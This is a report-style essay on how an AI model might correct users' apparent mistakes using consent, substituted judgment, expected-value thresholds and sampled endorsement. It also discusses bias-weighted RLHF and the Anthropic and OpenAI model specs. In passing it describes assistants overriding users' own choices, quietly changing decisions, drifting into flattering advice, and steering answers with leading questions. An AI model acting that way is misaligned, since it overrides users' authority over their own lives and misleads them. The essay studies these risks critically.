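When a person will be unable to reflect for a long time, someone else has to find a substitute for her endorsement. Advance consent relies on what she said beforehand, as when Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Under substituted judgment, a standard from medical ethics and law, the guardian tries to decide as she would if she were able. If there is too little evidence for either, guardians usually decide based on her best interests.

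| Basis for deciding | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance consent | She actually agreed | She may not have foreseen the situation |
| Substituted judgment | It can cover situations she never considered | It is a forecast, and whoever makes it may add their own wishes |
| Best interests | It needs no record of her views | It may ignore what was distinctive about her |

Suppose an investor tells her assistant to sell her shares if they fall by 30% while she is in surgery. They fall by 30%, but only because a trading error has briefly distorted the price. She would almost certainly want to wait, so substituted judgment does better here than following her instruction. But if the assistant may set aside her instructions whenever it predicts that she would change them, her consent no longer protects her from its mistakes. She could reduce the problem by explaining what the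 instruction is for, or by naming a person for the assistant to call.

Substituted judgment also faces the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour. If the investor has sold in a panic during every previous market fall, an assistant that predicts her behaviour will sell. An assistant that predicts what she would do on reflection may hold, but then it has to decide for itself that her past sales were mistakes. Her later comments on those sales would be better evidence than the sales themselves.

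Young children cannot give useful advance consent, and they have no earlier adult values from which to infer a judgment. Sharma and colleagues accept that children properly defer to their parents, so deference to someone else is not always a loss of power. A child's endorsement in later life is also an unreliable test. A girl whose parents make her practise the piano may be grateful at 30 partly because the practice taught her to love it. Kanwal and Tran's condition has the same problem with the final self. It is safer to favour things that leave a child more choices whatever she comes to value, such as learning to read.

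Dementia raises the opposite difficulty, because the person has a long history of values that may no longer match what she wants. A lifelong vegetarian with advanced dementia might reach for other people's ham sandwiches and enjoy them. Her earlier instructions and her family's substituted judgment both favour stopping her. One reason to follow them is that she could reflect when she formed her principles and cannot now. But she no longer understands the principle, will never regret eating the ham, and is the one who goes without it if she is stopped. Reflective endorsement favours her earlier values, but it does not explain why they should decide what she eats now.

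Kanwal and Tran mention accounts of informed consent that depend on a person's capacity. A person can lose the capacity to make some decisions and keep it for others. A woman who can't follow an explanation of her pension may still know that she is cold. An assistant in her home should ask her about the heating, and take questions about the pension to whoever has the legal authority to decide.

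## A decision rule for an AI

An assistant will rarely know whether a particular user would disown a particular choice, but it can learn how often people disown choices of that kind and use that rate to decide how to respond. When it notices an apparent error, it estimates the chance that the person would endorse a correction, then chooses a form of correction that suits that chance and the stakes. It then asks a sample of users whether they endorse the correction and uses their answers to improve its next estimate.

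### Acting without asking

Suppose the assistant can change a choice without consulting the user. Let m be the share of such apparent errors that people would disown on reflection. Let g be the gain from correcting one of those, and l the loss from a false correction, which changes something the person would have kept. If leaving the choice alone counts as zero, a correction is worth on average

m·g − (1 − m)·l.

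The assistant should therefore act only if m·g is greater than (1 − m)·l, or equivalently if

g/l > (1 − m)/m.

The gain has to be larger than the loss if people would disown half of these choices, and more than three times the loss if they would disown only a quarter.

The experiments on choices about risk supply some values of m.

| Where the figure comes from | m | g/l must be above |
|---|---|---|
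| Herweg and colleagues, clear violations only | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, counting every outcome except a changed choice as "not endorsed" | 0.47 | 1.13 |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, counting only violations that people resolved by changing the choice or dropping the rule | 0.78 | 0.28 |

An assistant that thought the gain and the loss were equally large would correct everybody if it used the last figure and nobody if it used either of the others. Yet the last two figures come from the same 468 violations and differ mainly in how they treat people who kept both the rule and the choice that broke it. The lower figure assumes that all of these people would keep their choices. The higher one leaves them out, which amounts to assuming that, if pressed, they would have split the same way as everyone else.

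The table is only an illustration, because the two teams used different rules, lotteries and participants, and Herweg and colleagues included people who had turned the rules down at the start. All three figures may also be too high. If people would go along with any rule 20% of the time, as they did with Nielsen and Rehbeck's control rules, the 0.47 falls to

(0.47 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.34,

and the gain has to be almost twice the loss.

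The loss includes the difference between the two options, the time the user may spend undoing the change, and any trust they lose in the assistant. Some people also mind being overruled even when the assistant is right. If being overruled makes them worse off by v each time, the assistant should make a correction only when it benefits them by more than v.

Making a change easy to undo reduces the loss, but only for people who notice it. Suppose a false correction costs a user $20 if she misses it and $1 if she catches it. The average loss is $2.90 if 90% of users catch it and $14.30 if only 30% do. An assistant that announces a change therefore needs much less confidence than one that makes it quietly.

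### When to ask first

Asking has a cost too, c, in attention and delay. If the user answers accurately, the assistant corrects only what she disowns, so asking is worth m·g − c. This beats saying nothing when c is less than m·g, and it beats acting without asking when c is less than (1 − m)·l. Asking is the best of the three when both hold, or

c/g < m < 1 − c/l.

For a phone contract, the gain and the loss might each be $20, and a question might take $2 worth of the user's attention. Asking is then best when m is between 10% and 90%.

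| m | Say nothing | Switch without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $0 | −$8.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.47 | $0 | −$1.20 | $7.40 |
| 0.78 | $0 | $11.20 | $13.60 |

The disagreement about how to count endorsement matters a great deal if an assistant acts on its own but hardly at all if it asks, so a developer with poor estimates of m should build an assistant that asks.

When the stakes are very small, the assistant should not ask. If the contracts differ by 20 cents, no answer could be worth $2 of attention, so the assistant should either make the switch or forget about it. Sometimes there is no time to ask, as at Mill's damaged bridge. Even if only one in twenty of the people stepping onto it did not know about the damage, a passer-by who seized them all would do more good than harm, as long as saving one person from the river outweighs the annoyance to the other 19.

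Real answers are less accurate than the formula assumes. Let h be the share of people who say yes to a correction they would endorse on fair reflection, and f the share who say yes to one they would not. Asking is then worth

m·h·g − (1 − m)·f·l − c.

With m at 0.30, h at 0.9 and f at 0.1, asking about the phone contract is still worth $2. If the assistant argues so well that f rises to 0.5, asking loses $3.60, and it would lose $1.60 even if the question took no time. Whether this assistant should ask therefore depends on its safeguards against leading questions.

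### How much proof to require

The rule can also express a standard of proof. An assistant that acts only when it is at least 90% sure treats a false correction as nine times as bad as a missed one, since 0.9/0.1 = 9. One that acts at just over 50% treats them as equally bad.

The economist Douglas Bernheim favours a demanding standard for overruling free choices. His 2025 article *What Is a Mistake?* concerns guardrails for behavioural policy. Ludwig and colleagues cite it as one of the few works that address the problem that a policy can change what people do without making them better off. Bernheim's experiments on improvable choices support the standard, because three reasonable methods of finding errors gave three different results for the same gambles.

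An AI has two further reasons for caution. If it says nothing about a user's mistake, she may notice it later or hear about it from a friend, but if it quietly changes a sound choice, she may never find out. Human advisers also misjudge people, but they do so in different ways, whereas an assistant with a million users can make the same false correction to all of them.

But doing nothing also harms people. Ludwig and colleagues reject "stop nudging" as an answer while people keep making serious and predictable mistakes. Their example is judges deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. Algorithmic predictions could reduce crime by up to 25% without more detention, or reduce detention by over 40% without more crime. If so, leaving the judges alone means jailing many people for no benefit, and those people had no say in the judges' choices.

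An AI's silence can also leave a user exposed to someone else's attempts to influence her. Credit card companies can bury a harsh late fee under an offer of bonus points. Regulators made them disclose the monthly payment that would clear a balance in three years, but this barely changed what people paid, perhaps because the figure appeared on the statement rather than where people paid. Ludwig and colleagues gave two typical card offers to a language model and asked for a plain summary with the important terms first. They did not test this on customers, but they expect that anyone choosing from the summary would understand the fees better, and that a company would find it hard to defeat such a tool by rewording its offers.

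Most of these examples do not conflict with Bernheim's standard, which applies to overruling people. An assistant can give someone a plain summary of a credit card offer without proof that she has made a mistake, because the summary does little harm if she already understood the offer. The assistant needs strong proof of a mistake to cancel her application.

### Which corrections need endorsement

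The forms of correction from the unfinished plane can be sorted in this way.

| Form of correction | Endorsement it needs |
|---|---|
| Inform | None |
| Prompt a second look | None, if the question is worth the interruption |
| Advise | Predicted |
| Change the default, with clear notice and an easy way back | Predicted, and checked on a sample |
| Change the default quietly, or in a way that is hard to reverse | Actual |
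| Infer what the person "really" wants and act on it | Actual |
| Override | Actual, usually given in advance |

An assistant doesn't need a user's endorsement to give her information, because her agreement doesn't affect whether it is true and she can ignore it. To advise her on what to do, the assistant needs some reason to think she would accept the advice once she had considered the facts. This is different from predicting that she will enjoy hearing it, and an assistant that confused the two would soon give only flattering advice.

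Overriding someone's choice based on a prediction is harder to justify, even when the expected benefit exceeds the expected loss. Suppose 5% of people who ride motorcycles without a helmet would disown the choice on reflection, and that for them a helmet is worth 30 times what the others lose by wearing one. Since 0.05 × 30 is greater than 0.95, an AI following the rule for acting without asking would make every rider wear a helmet. Nineteen in twenty riders would lose something they still value after full reflection, in order to benefit the twentieth.

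Asking scores better by the same arithmetic unless the burden of asking is nearly as great as what those riders stand to lose. But some riders would refuse a helmet when asked and regret it later, and if the gains were large enough, ignoring their answer could score higher. The rule adds up benefits and has no term for a rider's right to decide. That right is better treated as a limit on the rule. If there is time to ask, predicting that a competent adult would thank it does not entitle the assistant to override her choice about her own life.

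If a person consents in advance, an assistant can act later without relying only on a forecast of what they would endorse. In Save More Tomorrow, a programme Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in 2004, workers agreed to save part of their future pay rises, so nobody had to ask them again when a rise arrived. Their consent was informative because it covered one action, tied to an easily recognised event, and each worker had chosen the amount.

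Talking the plan through with a consultant also meant that workers who agreed to the deduction could plan for it. Under an ordinary default, Ludwig and colleagues point out, a worker who does not realise she is enrolled in a pension has less money at the end of the month and may borrow to make up the difference.

An assistant could ask for consent of the same kind, such as permission to cancel any free trial the user has not opened for two weeks. "Do whatever is best for my finances" is much weaker consent, because the assistant must then predict what the user would want in cases she has never considered. Even narrow consent can go out of date. A worker who has had twins since she signed up may need her whole pay rise, so a short notice before each increase is worth the few seconds it takes to read.

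### Learning from a sample

The published figures for m are only a starting point, and a modest number of answers from an assistant's own users would soon outweigh them. One simple method is to treat a published figure as though it were the answers of ten users. An assistant that starts from 0.30 then has three endorsements out of ten. If it asks 50 users and 30 endorse the correction, its estimate becomes

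(3 + 30) / (10 + 50) = 55%.

An assistant that starts from 78% and hears the same answers ends up at 63%, so the gap between the two assistants shrinks from 48 percentage points to 8. Fifty answers still leave a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and an assistant should also adjust for people who agree to anything.

The average can hide a group that the correction reliably harms. Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to raise workers' low pension contributions. Three-quarters of the workers have money to spare, and 80% of them would disown their low contributions. The rest are behind on their rent, and only 20% of them would disown theirs. Overall m is 65%, so with equal gains and losses the rule favours raising everyone's contributions. That would leave most of those behind on their rent worse off, and they can least afford it. The assistant should sample both groups and leave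 the second group alone unless its members ask for help.

The AI also has to be careful about what it counts as an answer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a content moderation campaign for the public good. The recommendation algorithm learned from how people behaved during the campaign and rearranged their feeds. As a result, the temporary campaign had lasting effects and made the platform more engaging, which nobody had intended.

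An assistant could fall into a similar loop if it moved users to a cheaper contract and counted everyone who didn't object as endorsing the change. Its estimate of m would rise, and it would move more people. It should keep the choices it has changed separate from the choices people made themselves, and count an endorsement only when someone has asked the user.

### Recommending what people would like to want

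*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of systems that already act on predicted ideals. The researchers asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained models to predict both answers from people's reactions to other articles. The models then recommended one article to each of several thousand new participants, based on either their predicted actual preference or their predicted ideal one.

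The table compares the two for the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. All scores except those in the first row are on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
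| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, so the lower rows do not just reflect who was keen to read it. People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but were gladder to have read them, and they would have paid about 19% more per month for the service. A system that learned only from clicks would have rated the "ideal" recommendations as worse.

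This is encouraging for predicted endorsement, though the benefits were small. Even people who got the ideal recommendation rated themselves below the middle of the scale for feeling better off, and they read only one article. A quick answer about what one would ideally read is also not the same as reflection. The ideal algorithm favoured personal finance tips over a paternity scandal, and some people may have said they wanted the tips, and later that the tips had done them good, because those answers are the respectable ones. Khambatta and colleagues also suggest letting users tell the algorithm how often they want each kind of content, so that it would follow a request instead of a prediction.

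*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) lists other ways to move algorithms from "wants" towards "shoulds". One is to observe people's behaviour over a longer period, so that the algorithm learns from each person's own habits. Another is to train on people who already decide well or are in a better state, such as safer drivers or happier users. This assumes that what these people do would suit everyone else, which may be true of braking distances but is doubtful for hobbies.

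Knowing a person's ideals is also not enough to advise her well. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) treats job recommendations based only on what people like, or only on their chances of being hired, as poor guides to their welfare. Its first field experiment tested combinations of the two, and its second tested new algorithms based on the first experiment's results. Developers could likewise test an AI's corrections on volunteers and redesign them before offering them to everybody.

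### Giving biased ratings less weight

Assistants can also pick up human biases in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters err in a predictable direction, the assistant will err in the same direction.

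*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) tries to prevent this by giving less weight to ratings that look biased. The standard model of a rater is

P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B measure how good the answers are and β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. When β is zero, the rating is a coin toss and the system learns nothing from it. Developers normally use one value of β for every rating. In the new method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the chance D that a bias influenced each rating, and then

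β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a rating loses half its weight and k controls how sharply the weight falls. In the larger of two experiments, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A rating with D at 0.3 therefore has a β of 0.95, and one with D at 0.5 has a β of 0.05. The system almost ignores a rating that the judge considers as likely to be sound as biased.

The experiments used simulated ratings. The larger experiment used about 29,000 test cases, each with a textbook answer and a biased one, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A model trained on these ratings in the usual way gave the textbook answer less than 2% of the time. With the new weights, it gave the textbook answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training. The improvement depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each bias. It was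 more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, and at most one point for the four where the judge was close to guessing.

The smaller experiment is relevant to the first step of the procedure, flagging errors. When the judge used the rater's answer, the trained model was right 55% of the time. When the judge used only whether the situation was likely to cause bias, the model was right 9% of the time, no better than with ordinary training. An answer is especially useful when the person has avoided an error that most people make, and a system that discounts every answer given in that situation loses that information. Likewise, an assistant should flag a user's choice because of something about the choice, not just because people often go wrong in such cases.

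The paper admits to a "risk of paternalism" in letting a model reinterpret what people say they prefer. Its defence is that it does so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for errors about probability. But those experiments mostly show only that people depart from a standard, and people may not disown the departure. Many defend the sunk cost fallacy, for example, which is one of the biases in the smaller dataset. The method already needs 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge. Developers could also ask some real raters to reconsider about 20 of their own ratings for each bias, and leave the weights unchanged for any bias that the raters stand by.

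### What users say they want

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many people want an AI to reason as they would with enough time and information. They surveyed 150 Americans about three imaginary kinds of AI, all equally accurate. One could not explain its decisions, one explained them but reasoned in an unfamiliar way, and one reasoned as "a thoughtful, informed person" would. About 87% could think of situations where they would prefer the last kind. A clear majority preferred it in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting, but few people minded which kind predicted the weather.

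In survey questions about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over a quarter of respondents called it essential that the AI decide much as they would with sufficient time and information, and another quarter called it very desirable. More than half wanted the AI to correct systematic errors or biases. Reflective endorsement offers a way to satisfy both wishes, since the AI would correct only what people themselves regard as biases. The survey did not cover what should happen when a person and the AI disagree about what counts as a bias. For example, a doctor might think it fair to favour younger patients for kidneys, while the AI classes this as a bias.

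The wording of the descriptions probably favored the human-like AI. Most people would choose "thoughtful" and "informed" over reasoning that "can feel unfamiliar or foreign", and nobody had to use any of the systems or give up accuracy to get the one they preferred. Keswani and colleagues also warn that the reasons a language model states often differ from the process that produced its answer. If so, a user may endorse the reasons an assistant gives for a correction without endorsing the real ones.

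### What the companies have written

Two leading AI companies now refer to people's considered wishes in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says that acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. The document also says Claude should respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. It should mention other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them, and it should not assume too much about what the user "really" wants. Silence is not treated as a safe choice either, since unhelpfulness is "never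 trivially 'safe'".

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. One of the spec's five values is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

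Anthropic's document uses a prediction of what the user would endorse to determine which kinds of reliance are acceptable, while under OpenAI's, a prediction that she will regret something justifies asking her about it but not acting on the prediction. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the mistakes they risk differ in how much harm they do. If Claude wrongly guesses that a user doesn't want a programming lesson, she can ask for one, so the harm is tiny. Wrongly refusing to send her email could harm her much more.

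Neither document specifies how likely regret must be before the model mentions it, how long or well informed the imagined reflection should be, or how to check the model's forecasts. Neither covers users whose considered view depends on how the question is put. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little independent guidance on writing such documents.

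Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email is fairly easy, since asking a question takes seconds and most people know they write worse emails when furious. A harder case would be a user who has spent a month on a resignation letter, where the assistant estimates a 40% chance that she will regret sending it. By the rule above, the assistant should tell her once why it is worried and ask whether she still wants to send it. If she does, it should do so.
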